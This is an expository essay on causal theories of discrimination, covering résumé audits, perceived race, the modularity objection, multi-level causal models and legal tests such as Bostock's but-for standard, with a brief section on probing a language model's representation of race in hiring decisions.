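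His method is harder to apply when there are more signals. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics staged a version in which actors of the opposite sex copied the candidates' words and gestures. Many spectators reacted worse to the male Clinton than they had to the original, partly because he smiled so much. People judge a smile differently in a man and a woman, so this reaction doesn't show that Clinton faced no sexism. If the actor had to change every gesture that people read differently by gender, the changes might never end. Weinberger concludes that the question then stops having a clear causal meaning. An interview with Jamal would raise similar problems, whereas his résumé has few enough signals to list.

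### When the employer is mistaken

Some philosophers argue that races must exist because they explain discrimination. Singh and Wodak (2023), in *Does Race Best Explain Racial Discrimination?*, reply that the discriminator's attitudes are a better explanation. They imagine an employer who sees the name Jamal, takes the applicant to be Black and rejects him. In one version Jamal is Black, and in the other he is white. Their argument has four steps:

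1. The employer discriminates in both versions.
2. Jamal's actual race doesn't explain why the employer rejected the white Jamal, because the employer was wrong about it.
3. The employer's belief is enough to explain that rejection. The same belief is present when Jamal is Black, so his actual race adds nothing to the explanation.
4. The employer has the same reasons in both versions, so the explanation should be the same.

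An applicant's university, like a name, can lead an employer to mistake the applicant's race or religion. In another of their examples, an employer rejects Mary, a Catholic, because she has a degree from Brigham Young, a Mormon university, and the employer assumes she is a Mormon. If Mary became a Mormon while her application was pending, the employer's reason for rejecting her would not change. An employer could likewise reject a white graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, on the assumption that the graduate is Black.

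US courts disagree about whether Title VII protects people from discrimination based on a mistaken belief about their national origin. In *Burrage v. FedEx Freight*, a Black employee sued for discrimination after co-workers harassed him as "the Mexican". The court ruled in 2012 that Title VII didn't protect him. Other courts have protected people in this position. Singh and Wodak argue that the narrower view cannot explain why the white Jamal has suffered a serious wrong.

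Weinberger describes a view on which discrimination requires the employer to perceive the applicant's race accurately. He accepts that, on this view, a white applicant whom an employer mistook for Black would not be a victim of racial discrimination. He builds accuracy into a causal model because, he argues, discrimination mostly works through accurate perceptions. On the perception account, by contrast, the employer's belief has the same effect whether or not it is true. An audit can't settle the disagreement, because its applicants are fictitious and have no actual race for the employer to get right or wrong.

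Singh and Wodak make a strong case about the employer's reasons, but they don't show that Jamal's actual race had no part in causing the rejection. His parents may have chosen his name partly because the family is Black. Singh and Wodak accept that race might cause a perception in this way, but say it still isn't among the employer's reasons. Their argument therefore leaves open whether race helps explain the names, degrees and other cues that employers respond to.

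### What people perceive along with race

Even if the treatment is a perception of race, researchers have to decide what that perception includes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann contrast a thin view, on which people perceive only something like skin colour or ancestry, with a thick one. On the thick view, perceiving someone as Black or white brings with it beliefs and associations, often about class or crime, that affect how the perceiver understands everything else about the person.

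They give the example of a prosecutor who reads that an arrestee has no previous arrests. If the prosecutor believes that Black people face a higher risk of arrest, a clean record will seem surprising for a Black arrestee and ordinary for a white one. The files match, but the prosecutor understands them differently. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann therefore change the formula for the effect of perceived race. In slightly simpler notation than theirs, it becomes

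E[Y(b, bx) − Y(w, wx)],

where bx is the record as the prosecutor understands it when the arrestee seems Black, and wx is the same record when the arrestee seems white. They don't mean that race and the record are two separate causes that interact. They compare this to reading the word "effect", whose meaning doesn't come from combining the meaning of "e" with the meaning of "ffect".

The same thing could happen with Jamal's degree. A Howard degree may seem typical for a Black applicant and unusual for a white one, so if both résumés list it, the applicants have the same degree but differ in how typical it seems for someone of their race. The employers in the invented example didn't react this way, but real employers might.

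This affects what a researcher should control for. Suppose employers call back Black applicants 4 percentage points less often, and 3 of those points arise because employers assume Black applicants grew up poor. An auditor adds a line to every résumé showing that the applicant's parents are doctors, and the gap falls to 1 point. On the thin view, the auditor has removed the effect of class and isolated the effect of race. On the thick view, the assumption about poverty was part of perceiving the applicant as Black, so the auditor has removed the part of the treatment that caused three-quarters of the gap.

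Controls can also be hard to apply evenly. *Audit Experiments of Racial Discrimination and the Importance of Symmetry* examines studies in which researchers email legislators under Black or white names and state the sender's political party, to rule out assumptions about party as an explanation for any difference in treatment. A legislator can see the name without opening the email but must open it to learn the party. The effect of race with party held constant is therefore defined only for legislators who can see both cues. Similarly, an employer who stops reading an application at the name "Jamal" will not see the parents' occupations.

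### Evidence for the thick view

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann base their argument on the empirical claim that perceiving race often includes perceiving things like class and criminality. They cite research in which people more readily interpreted a push as violent when the person pushing was Black. Other studies they cite found that Black names lead people to make assumptions about social class and criminal records.

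Class also affects which race people perceive. In a 2011 experiment by Freeman and colleagues, people were more likely to categorise the same face as white when it was shown with a suit and tie than with a janitor's overalls. Rose sees the same influence in Gaddis's finding that people are less likely to read a Black name as Black when educated mothers tend to choose it.

Rose found a related pattern in survey data on young Americans. Adjusting for education, location and test scores reduces the wage gap between Black and white workers, but it also reduces the differences between the groups in skin shade and in how likely listeners are to think the speaker is Black. If employers judge race mainly by speech, these adjustments explain less of the wage gap than they seem to, because part of the reduction comes from comparing workers who sound more alike. Rose suggests that two Harvard mathematics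 graduates named Emily and Latisha may likewise differ less in perceived race than other women with those names.

These findings show that perceptions of race and class influence each other, but not that one is part of the other. The same results could occur if people perceived race first and then inferred class from it. Controlling for class would still be a problem in that case, because the belief about class would be an effect of the treatment, and holding it fixed would leave only the direct effect of perceived race. The warning about controls therefore holds even without the thick view, which is needed only for the stronger claim that researchers cannot separate the two perceptions even in principle. These experiments don't establish that stronger claim.

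To call a gap discriminatory, a researcher must make a normative assumption about which perceptions a decision-maker may fairly act on. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss a 2022 study by Gaebler and colleagues, which found that prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates when their charges and arrest records matched. Gaebler and colleagues took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect on charging. Concluding that there was little discrimination also requires assuming that prosecutors ought to treat matching records alike. Someone who thinks prosecutors should give less weight to arrests that resulted from discriminatory policing would reject that assumption.

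People can accept either premise without the other. In the example of the doctors' children, someone who takes the thin view can still count all 4 points as discrimination because they think employers shouldn't assume Black applicants are poor. Someone who takes the thick view could think only the last point is wrongful. Experiments on perception can't settle that moral disagreement.

### Perception in a language model

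It isn't obvious what would count as a language model perceiving Jamal's race when it evaluates his résumé. An auditor could ask the model what race he is, but a model that links a name to a race when asked may not do so when it evaluates a résumé. Asking first could also change the decision, because the question puts race into the prompt.

Researchers can also look inside the model. Karvonen and Marks found a direction in models' activations that separates Black from white applicants, and moving the activations along it changed hiring decisions. A researcher could treat the position along this direction as the model's perception of race and measure how far the names "Jamal" and "Howard" each shift it. This would directly measure the first stage, which is difficult to do with a human employer. But the direction may also capture class, so Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's question about what the perception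 includes still applies.

Researchers can investigate that question more directly in a model than in a person. They could find a second direction, for social class, move the activations to a neutral point along it, and test whether the model still distinguishes Black applicants from white ones. If it did, the model's representations of race and class would be at least partly separable, though this would not show whether they are separable in human employers.

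Greiner's moment of first perception has no clear equivalent in a language model, which processes a prompt through many layers before it answers. Still, an auditor can usually tell what comes before the treatment and what comes after. The rest of the résumé is fixed before the model runs. But if the model writes an assessment of Jamal's experience before deciding whether to interview him, his name may have influenced the assessment. Holding the assessment fixed could then hide discrimination, just as holding a human interviewer's marks fixed could.

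Singh and Wodak's account is harder to apply because it explains discrimination by the discriminator's motivating reasons, and people dispute whether a language model has reasons or only internal states that affect its output. Weinberger's account requires only that names track race outside the experiment and that changing them changes the model's decision. An auditor can therefore describe the test as a change of signals without first settling whether the model has beliefs. The auditor still has to decide which parts of the résumé count as signals of race and which as qualifications.

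## The objection that race cannot be separated from what makes it up

Auditors treat some parts of a résumé as signals of race and the rest as facts about an applicant who could have been of any race. Some philosophers and legal scholars think nobody can divide a résumé, or a life, this way. In their view, facts such as people's names, neighborhoods and schools partly make up race, so changing someone's race already changes some of those facts. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) argued that the usual causal model of discrimination is wrong. That model treats race as something a researcher could change in otherwise identical people.

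### The modularity argument

Mossé and colleagues reconstruct the argument in steps. Applied to race, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone suffers direct racial discrimination only if her race causes others to treat her worse.
2. In a causal model, it must be possible to change each variable without that change already being a change in another variable.
3. Social facts such as names, neighbourhoods and schooling partly make up race, and a model of discrimination often has to include some of those facts.
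4. Therefore, causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

The second premise is modularity. It can hold when one variable affects another, as group membership affects the test score in the admissions example, but it fails when the two variables are not separate things.

Suppose a society has a high caste and a low caste. People count as low-caste if they have at least two of three features: a surname from a traditional list, a home in the old quarter, and a rural dialect. A researcher puts caste and all three features into one causal model, then asks how employers would treat a high-caste woman if she were low-caste but had the same surname, home and dialect. A computer can calculate an answer by replacing the equation for caste with a constant. But the answer describes no possible person, since anyone with those features is high-caste by definition.

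This objection differs from Holland's, which is that nobody could manipulate race. The woman in the example could become low-caste quite easily by moving to the old quarter and picking up the dialect, but not while all three features stayed the same.

Some have proposed avoiding this objection by studying perceptions or signals of race, but Mossé and colleagues accept neither proposal. The same problem arises for perceptions because, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue, people may not perceive race separately from class or schooling. Weinberger argues that names signal race but do not constitute it. Mossé and colleagues reply that he would have to say the same about every other relevant feature in the model, such as the applicant's university and field of work, which would leave almost nothing for race to consist of.

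### Causal and constitutive diagrams

The argument comes mainly from *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020). Hu and Kohler-Hausmann distinguish causal relations, which connect separate things over time, from constitutive ones, which make something the kind of thing it is. For example, two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule. Removing one of the hydrogen atoms leaves a hydroxide ion, so it makes no sense to ask how water behaves without that atom.

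Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main analogy is with religion. An analyst could draw a causal diagram with arrows from being Catholic to attending Sunday Mass and to believing in papal infallibility, the doctrine that the Pope cannot err in certain formal teachings. By modularity, the analyst could then replace Sunday Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue for all Catholics, without changing the religion or its other effects. They think this is absurd, because such practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is.

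Proponents of this objection acknowledge that individual Catholics differ. Someone who rejects the Pope's authority and hasn't been to Mass since she was six may still be a Catholic, and a tester could easily describe such a candidate to an employer. But they deny that the employer's response would reveal the effect of Catholicism with the Pope's influence removed, because the Pope's role would still be part of what "Catholic" means to everyone involved.

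Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the same reasoning to sex and the Berkeley admissions data. The usual causal diagram has one arrow from sex to choice of department and another from sex to admission. The diagram therefore represents sex as a trait that exists apart from the subjects men and women choose. But more men than women apply to study mathematics, and people associate mathematics with men. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that patterns like these partly make up sex as a social status. If women and men applied to mathematics departments at equal rates, being a woman would mean something different. Knowing how universities would treat women in that world may therefore tell us little about whether they actually discriminate.

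This criticism damages some counterfactuals more than others. Asking what racial gap would remain if Black and white families lived in equally wealthy neighbourhoods requires imagining a very different society. Changing the sex on one application to a mathematics department leaves society as it is, including the associations people make between sex and mathematics. That test still works, although Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would deny that it isolates the effect of sex from the effect of those associations.

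As an alternative, they propose constitutive diagrams, which would show the practices, beliefs and social relations that make up a category. An analyst would use one to ask how the category's meaning would change if some of those constituents changed. For example, a diagram for sex might include the association between men and mathematics, and the analyst would ask what being a woman would mean without it. The diagram alone would not show whether a practice is discriminatory, because judging that also requires a moral view about which ways of acting on the category are wrong.

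Hu and Kohler-Hausmann begin their argument that sex must have social constituents with a purely physical trait, attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them would be acting unfairly, but this isn't the kind of wrong that discrimination law exists to prevent, because the trait has no social significance. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and treated them worse in other ways, there would be a reason to protect them. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann conclude that a category that needs protection must consist of more than a physical trait.

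The example shows only that social facts explain why some categories need protection, not that those facts are part of the categories. Stigma, for instance, is a good reason to forbid employers to discriminate against people with HIV, but having HIV means being infected with a virus, whether or not the infection is stigmatized. Race may well differ from HIV in this respect, but showing this requires an argument about what race is.

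Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also don't provide a way to tell constituents from effects. Even with Catholicism, they say only that papal infallibility is not modular if it is a constituent. The distinction can change what a researcher reports. An essay in Phenomenal World (2020) compares two diagrams of race and wages. The first has a single arrow from race to wages. The second adds a variable for a worker's position in a segmented labour market, where some groups are confined to worse jobs. The same wage gap can be a direct effect of race in the first diagram and a partly indirect effect in the second. According to the essay, researchers cannot choose between the diagrams using the empirical facts alone.

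*Racial difference and difference-making* (Hu, 2026) describes a tension in causal research on race. Such research compares people who are otherwise equal, but if social differences define race, people of different races cannot be equal in all those respects. Hu wants to resolve this tension without giving up the research.

### When a counterfactual about race is true

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what would make a counterfactual about race true or false. Their example is "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." To evaluate it, someone has to decide which facts to hold fixed, change Nora's ethnicity, and work out whether the decision changes.

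One way to judge a counterfactual is with a structural causal model. The other comes from the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, who used possible worlds, or complete ways things could have been. On their account, the sentence is true if the college admits Nora in the worlds most like the actual one except that she isn't Latina.

The answer depends on which world counts as most similar. Suppose the college rejects everyone who scores below 70 on a test, and Nora scored 65 after attending a poor school in a mostly Latino neighbourhood. If being Latina is only a matter of ancestry, the most similar world may be one in which she has different ancestors but the same school and score. The college still rejects her, so the sentence is false. If her neighbourhood and schooling are part of what being Latina is, the most similar world may be one in which she went to a better school and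 scored 75. The college then admits her, so the sentence is true.

Lewis gave rules for ranking worlds by similarity. The most important is to avoid large violations of the laws of nature, and the next is to match the particular facts of the actual world exactly over as much of space and time as possible. Kasirzadeh and Smart point out that nobody has worked out how to apply such rules to social categories. Pearl suggests that people can agree on similarity because they share a mental model of how the world works. Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people's models differ with their position in society, and that agreement would not settle the ethical question of which worlds to compare.

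Kasirzadeh and Smart then ask which theories of race allow a counterfactual that varies race. If race is an inherited physical trait, a counterfactual can vary it, but that view is scientifically outdated. For sceptics, who think races don't exist, there is nothing to vary. The version of social constructionism that Kasirzadeh and Smart discuss keeps racial categories in order to fight injustice, and they argue that nobody can then vary race separately from that purpose.

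Their conclusion that counterfactual fairness may require the discredited biological view of race is too strong. Caste in the invented society is entirely social, yet it is clear what it would mean for a high-caste person to be low-caste.

Sceptics about race can still make counterfactual claims about perceived race, just as someone who doesn't believe in witches can say that a woman would have lived if her neighbours hadn't believed she was one. Kasirzadeh and Smart object that researchers must say what race is before they can say what it is to perceive it. But a historian can describe what villagers believed about witches without a true theory of witches, and a researcher can describe what employers believe about race in the same way.

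Their practical advice is more convincing. They give designers of fair or explainable systems ten questions to answer before using counterfactuals about social categories. Designers should say what they take race to be, why they chose that view and whom they consulted. They should justify their method of evaluating counterfactuals and check whether another method would give a different answer. They should also explain which imagined cases they count as similar, what they lose by turning race into a variable, how race works in the setting they are studying, and whether their choices could hinder efforts against injustice.

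To answer these questions about Nora, the designers would have to say whether her school belongs with her ethnicity or with her qualifications. The questions don't determine which answer they should give.

### Race as a higher-level description

Mossé and colleagues agree that race and what makes it up can't be in the same causal model. They argue that this rules out causal models of discrimination only if every relevant variable has to be in a single model. They propose using two models, one that describes people in detail and another that describes them more coarsely.

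They illustrate this with the bird that has learned to peck at anything red. In the low-level model, the exact shade of an object affects whether the bird pecks, while in the high-level model its colour does. Neither model contains both shade and colour, so neither violates modularity. A rule called an alignment connects the models by translating low-level descriptions into high-level ones, so that crimson and scarlet become red, and cyan and turquoise become blue.

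An alignment is useful only if the two models agree about what happens when something changes. Mossé and colleagues call this causal consistency and write it as

τ(P_low(I)) = P_high(τ(I)).

I is a change made in the low-level model, such as replacing a crimson object with a cyan one, and τ is the alignment. P_low(I) gives the probabilities of the change's results in that model. The left side translates those results into high-level terms. The right side translates the change itself, from crimson-to-cyan into red-to-blue, and then gives its results in the high-level model. In both cases, the bird stops pecking. The condition would fail if the bird pecked at crimson things but ignored scarlet ones, because making an object red would then have no single result.

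In this framework, race corresponds to colour, and its constituents correspond to shades. Race causes an outcome if changing someone's race, by changing some of those constituents, changes the outcome. The framework doesn't specify the constituents, so people with different theories of race can use different alignments.

In the invented society, the alignment is the rule that having two of the three features makes someone low-caste. Suppose two firms, Arden and Birch, know all three features of every applicant. Arden calls back 12 percent of high-caste applicants and 8 percent of low-caste ones. Birch starts from a callback rate of 12 percent and subtracts 3 percentage points for the surname, 2 for the dialect and 1 for a home in the old quarter.

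| Low-caste features | Caste | Callback rate at Arden | Callback rate at Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | 12% | 12% |
| Old quarter | High | 12% | 11% |
| Dialect | High | 12% | 10% |
| Surname | High | 12% | 9% |
| Old quarter and dialect | Low | 8% | 9% |
| Surname and old quarter | Low | 8% | 8% |
| Surname and dialect | Low | 8% | 7% |
| All three | Low | 8% | 6% |

Arden meets the consistency condition exactly, because a high-caste applicant's chance of a callback falls by 4 points no matter how she becomes low-caste. It therefore makes sense to say that caste causes the worse treatment, even though caste consists of other things.

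This answers the claim that causal models can't represent discrimination, but it doesn't justify every use of them. The high-level model leaves out the constituents of caste, such as living in the old quarter, so it can't separate their effects from the effect of caste itself. Path-specific fairness often requires separating such effects. If choice of department partly makes up sex, as Hu and Kohler-Hausmann believe, the high-level model leaves out department and can't define a direct effect of sex with department held fixed.

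A researcher can still use the low-level model to compare people who share a constituent, such as high-caste and low-caste residents of the old quarter. Mossé and colleagues describe an audit in which a man and a woman both wear skirts to job interviews. In a single model, giving them the same clothes would imply that clothing is not part of gender. In their framework, clothing can be part of gender, and the auditor holds it fixed to compare how employers treat women who conform to gender norms and men who don't.

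### Applying the framework to a résumé audit

A résumé gives only a few facts about a person, so many different people could have the same one. Mossé and colleagues classify each résumé by the group that is most common among those people. If R₁ and R₂ are the races most common among people who match two résumés, the audit measures the effect of race when

P(callback | do(R₁)) − P(callback | do(R₂)) = P(callback | do(résumé 1)) − P(callback | do(résumé 2)).

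The equation requires that everything about the applicant that affects the callback is on the résumé. This is reasonable for an audit with fictitious applicants, because the employer sees nothing else. The equation also requires that the alignment between race and its constituents is causally consistent, which Mossé and colleagues leave as an open question.

On this account, changing a name doesn't always change the applicant's race. If most people named Greg with Howard degrees are Black, changing Jamal to Greg on a Howard graduate's résumé doesn't change the race assigned to it. At Arden, one of the invented firms, adding the low-caste surname to the file of someone who lives in the old quarter makes her low-caste, and her callback rate falls from 12 to 8 percent. Someone with neither of the other features remains high-caste when the surname is added, and Arden treats her the same as before.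 An auditor who used only the second kind of file would miss Arden's discrimination.

At Birch, the surname lowers the callback rate by 3 points in both files, even though it changes the applicant's caste in only one of them. So the audit result alone can't show whether the auditor tested the effect of caste or only the effect of a surname.

The people who match a résumé may also be unusual for their group. An engineering résumé may describe a fairly typical group of men under the name Andrew, but a smaller and less typical group of women under the name Anne. Mossé and colleagues don't think this makes the comparison useless, since an auditor may believe that women engineers deserve the same opportunities as men engineers. But finding no gap between the two résumés would not show that employers treat men and women equally in general.

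### One change of race, many changes underneath

Birch doesn't meet the consistency condition, because the effect of caste there depends on how someone's caste changes. There are four kinds of high-caste applicant and four kinds of low-caste applicant, so there are 16 possible changes from high to low. If someone with none of the three features acquires all of them, her callback rate falls by 6 points. If someone gives up the surname but acquires the dialect and a home in the old quarter, she also becomes low-caste, but her callback rate stays at 9 percent.

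The same problem arises in real audits. An auditor can change the gender most people would associate with a résumé by replacing Anne with Andrew, or by replacing Barnard, a women's college, with Columbia, the coeducational university affiliated with it. Mossé and colleagues note that these two edits may affect callbacks differently, though both count as changes of gender.

To report a single effect, a researcher has to combine the effects of the different changes. At Birch, the simple average is 3 points and the maximum is 6. If almost everyone in the society has either none of the features or all three, an average weighted by population would be close to 6. Mossé and colleagues say the choice between these measures is partly moral. An average gives priority to ordinary experience, whereas the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw argued that courts should pay particular attention to especially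 marginalised women, including Black women. Someone who agrees with her may care more about the largest effect.

Mossé and colleagues also mention the geometric mean, which multiplies the effects together and takes a root of the product. It would be a poor choice for Birch because one of the 16 effects is zero. That makes the geometric mean zero too, so the firm would appear not to discriminate even though it penalises every low-caste feature.

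The researcher also has to decide how much inconsistency to accept. Mossé and colleagues allow the two sides of the consistency equation to differ by a small amount, ε, and say that the right limit depends on the purpose. More inconsistency might be acceptable in a broad explanation of inequality across a society than in an explanation of one firm's decisions. They don't claim that any plausible account of gender or race would meet a reasonable limit in every setting.

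Woodward (2026), in *Race as a Cause*, argues that such difficulties are a reason to stop treating race as a cause. He accepts that claims about the effect of race on income or education involve ambiguous interventions and violate modularity. He would replace them with causal claims about the specific economic and social mechanisms that put people at a disadvantage because of race. At Birch, this would mean reporting the penalties for surname, dialect and neighbourhood. *On Interpreting Causal Effects of Race* treats the overall effect as more useful, as a starting point in the search for such mechanisms.

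Birch's three penalties are more informative than any single figure for caste. But someone who saw only the penalties would not know that the firm was disadvantaging one caste. They would also need to know that the three features together make up caste, which is the information an alignment provides.

### Social meanings as an explanation

Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman, in *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes*, object to the first premise of the modularity argument, denying that discrimination consists in a feature of the victim causing her treatment. "Because" has one meaning in "he was injured because she drove into him" and another in "Gideon wouldn't let Oona watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child". Gideon's decision is explained by what society expects of children and the adults who look after them, not by Oona's age alone. Dembroff and colleagues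 call this a social explanation and argue that discrimination law needs such explanations.

They propose that courts ask what expectations society attaches to being a man or a woman, whether those expectations explain the employer's decision, and whether the decision is wrongful. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins*, for example, a firm refused to promote a woman it considered too aggressive. The firm's objection makes sense only given the norm that women shouldn't be aggressive.

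Dembroff and colleagues also describe an employer who fires anyone emotive, sensitive or caring, because he looks down on qualities he considers effeminate. He fires both men and women for these qualities, so changing a worker's sex while holding their behaviour fixed would not change his decision, even though social attitudes to women explain whom he fires.

Mossé and colleagues interpret the proposal as replacing causal explanations of discrimination with constitutive ones, which explain what something is rather than what caused it. They object that this conflicts with how auditors, courts and victims describe discrimination. A further problem is that a firing is an event someone brought about, so it needs a causal explanation.

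Dembroff and colleagues use causal language themselves when they write that a social explanation identifies the cause of Gideon's decision at the level of norms and meanings. This claim is compatible with a high-level causal model in which being a child means having a certain place in society as well as a certain age. Gideon would have let Oona watch if she had been an adult, and he might also have let her watch if society had different expectations about children. Both counterfactuals describe what affected his decision.

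The employer who dislikes effeminacy is a harder case. Mossé and colleagues suggest that a model of gender could have four values, separating men and women who conform to gender norms from those who don't. In this employer's firm, a conforming woman is emotive and loses her job, while a conforming man is unemotional and keeps his. A model with these values would therefore show an effect of gender that the simple swap does not.

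However, it would find the same effect at a bomb-disposal unit that dismissed emotive people only because the work requires calm. To tell the two employers apart, a researcher has to ask whether each employer would still dismiss emotive workers if that employer didn't associate emotion with women. The first employer would stop, but the bomb-disposal unit would not. This question is about social meanings, as Dembroff and colleagues recommend, but it is also causal, and answering it requires imagining a change only in an employer's beliefs.

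## What to hold fixed as a moral and legal choice

Analysts who agree on the data can still disagree about whether a decision-maker discriminated, because they hold different facts fixed. Suppose prosecutors are deciding whether to charge 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people arrested for the same offence. The prosecutors charge people with a prior arrest more often.

| | Black arrestees | Share charged | White arrestees | Share charged |
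|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior arrest | 600 | 80% | 400 | 80% |
| No prior arrest | 400 | 30% | 600 | 30% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 60% | 1,000 | 50% |

An analyst working for the prosecutors compares people with the same record and finds no gap, while one working for the defendants compares everyone and finds a gap of 10 percentage points. Both calculations are correct. More of the Black arrestees have a record, and the prosecutors treat people with the same record alike, so the gap disappears when the analyst holds record fixed.

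### Whether to control for the record

The right comparison depends partly on how people acquired their records. Suppose Black and white residents broke the law equally often, but police stopped Black residents more. With equal policing, 400 people in each group would have had a prior arrest, so 200 of the Black arrestees have a record only because of the extra stops. A record raises the chance of a charge by 50 percentage points, so those 200 records led to 100 extra charges, which account for the whole gap. If half of the extra records instead reflected a real difference in offending, unequal policing would account for only half the gap, or 5 points.

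Even these facts don't settle what the prosecutors should have done. In their defence, they didn't make the stops, and they may be unable to tell which arrests were unfair. Greiner and Rubin's method fits this view, because it holds fixed whatever happened before the decision-maker perceived someone's race. In a passage that Kohler-Hausmann quotes, they acknowledge that the method depends on being willing to excuse the decision-maker for earlier events.

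*Sex, Causation, and Algorithms*, by contrast, argues that equal protection prohibits compounding prior injustice. On that principle, a prosecutor who charges someone because of a record that biased policing produced harms that person a second time. The argument is stronger for arrests that never led to a conviction, since they are weaker evidence that the person did anything wrong. An analyst who accepted this argument might hold convictions fixed but not arrests, and could arrive at yet another figure.

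Experts in court have similar disagreements, often in technical language. Hu's *Law, Liberation, and Causal Inference* describes one about sentencing. One expert wants to compare only people with the same history of parole violations. Another objects that race affects who gets a parole violation, so the comparison would remove part of the effect they are trying to measure. Hu argues that this dispute looks statistical but is really about race and which differences justify different treatment.

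The choice of what to hold fixed can decide a case. Kohler-Hausmann describes 18 federal sting operations in New York in which agents recruited people to rob drug dealers who didn't exist. None of the 95 defendants was white. In 2015, a judge refused even to order the government to hand over records about how it chose its targets. One reason was that the defendants could not identify a white person whom agents had left alone after that person told an informant about robbing drug dealers. Kohler-Hausmann had submitted an expert report in the case.

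The plaintiffs in *Floyd v. City of New York* persuaded a court in 2013 that police made more stops in Black and Hispanic areas even after accounting for crime and other local conditions. Kohler-Hausmann points out that the same analysis might fail in a more segregated city, where few Black neighbourhoods have a comparable white one. Plaintiffs there could lose because of the segregation, even if the police were no fairer.

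An analyst who decides to correct for past disadvantage must also choose the size of the correction. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019) describes a hypothetical student, Jamal, who has a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. The analyst could compare him with a white student at the same school who also has a 3.7, or with one who has a 3.9 if the correction uses that school's racial gap in grades. If the correction uses the national gap, the counterpart could be a white student with a 3.82 at a mostly white school nearby. If an employer requires a 3.85, only the counterpart with a 3.9 gets the job, so only that comparison suggests that Jamal lost the job because of his race. All three comparisons use real gaps or real grades, so the data alone cannot show which is fair. Path-specific fairness requires the same kind of choice.

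### Discrimination as an evaluative concept

Kohler-Hausmann takes the title of her article from a 1984 *Saturday Night Live* sketch in which Eddie Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white make-up and goes around New York as "Mr. White". A shopkeeper gives him a free newspaper. A bank lends him $50,000 although he has no collateral, credit or identification.

She treats the sketch as an ideal audit and assumes that Murphy's dress and manner stay the same. On that assumption, the shopkeeper would have charged him for the newspaper if he had appeared Black, but she denies that this fact alone makes the shopkeeper's behaviour discrimination. Suppose another shopkeeper gave free newspapers only to people without freckles. The same kind of counterfactual would be true, but most people would think him eccentric. She thinks the first shopkeeper's case is different because of what being Black or white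 means in American society and the moral judgment that people shouldn't hand out favours on that basis.

She therefore calls discrimination a thick ethical concept, the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for a concept that both describes and evaluates. Calling a soldier a coward, for example, reports that he gave in to fear and criticizes him for it. On her definition, discrimination is an action or practice that acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. Applying the definition requires an account of the category and a theory of fair treatment, and she deliberately leaves both open.

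To illustrate a concept that a causal test would miss, she describes an island where Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. A visiting anthropologist could take away a Royal's cape and stick and see that people no longer step aside. This would show that the cape and stick matter, but not whether stepping aside is a humiliation, a mark of respect or a practical way of sharing a narrow pavement.

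Kohler-Hausmann accepts that audits can provide evidence of discrimination. She thinks they persuade people because almost everyone already agrees that Black and white applicants with the same credentials deserve the same response. Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020) makes the related point that auditors match applicants' work experience but not their favourite colours or pets, because they assume that an employer has no good reason to care about colours or pets.

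Even matching education requires a judgment about what is fair. If a city has neglected its Black schools, an employer may value the same diploma less when a Black applicant holds it. An auditor could give both applicants a diploma from a mostly white school, but the Black applicant would then be unusual. Integrated schools may be too rare to use instead.

People with different views of fair treatment can accept the same counterfactual and still disagree about whether it shows discrimination. In the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, an expert for the plaintiffs estimated that an Asian American man with a 25 percent chance of admission would have had a chance of more than 36 percent if Harvard had treated him as white, and more than 95 percent if it had treated him as African American. Kohler-Hausmann, writing before the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard, argued that such figures could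 not show whether the policy was wrongful. Supporters of affirmative action could accept every number and still defend the policy as a remedy for injustice.

Some of those supporters would call the policy justified discrimination, while Kohler-Hausmann's definition excludes justified policies, so that part of the disagreement is about the meaning of a word. Her more important claim is that no causal measurement can by itself establish that a wrong occurred, and this is right however people define discrimination. The measurement can still be needed, just as a murder trial may depend on an autopsy that establishes that a bullet killed someone, even though the autopsy can't establish that the killing was murder.

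Kohler-Hausmann also concludes that causation cannot separate disparate treatment from disparate impact. If a state nursery programme admitted only children who had never worn pink, changing a child's sex while holding clothing fixed would not change the admission decision, so the rule would count as neutral under a causal test. She thinks that would be a strange conclusion, given what pink means. Lawyers can still distinguish the two kinds of claim in other ways, but they would need to explain why some uses of a feature like wearing pink count as treating people differently by sex.

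### The but-for test

Pearl supports his causal account of discrimination with a sentence from *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, the ruling behind his definition of a direct effect. The court asked how the employer would have treated a worker of another race, with everything else unchanged. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) notes that legal scholars don't consider the ruling especially influential. The court's formula also doesn't specify what "everything else" includes. In the charging example, the answer depends on whether it includes the arrest record.

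The Supreme Court faced this problem in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which covered three lawsuits. As *‘Sex’ and Religion after Bostock* explains, the decision established that Title VII forbids employers to fire people for being gay or transgender. The Court used a but-for test, under which sex is a cause of a firing, though not necessarily the only one, if the employer would not have fired the employee had the employee's sex been different.

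Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman begin their article with an example from the oral argument. Two employees each announce that they married their partner Bill last weekend. The employer fires the man and gives the woman a few days off to celebrate. The table shows how an employer who fires anyone with a same-sex spouse would treat each possible couple.

| Employee | Spouse | Decision |
|---|---|---|
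| Man | Man | Fire |
| Woman | Man | Keep |
| Woman | Woman | Fire |
| Man | Woman | Keep |

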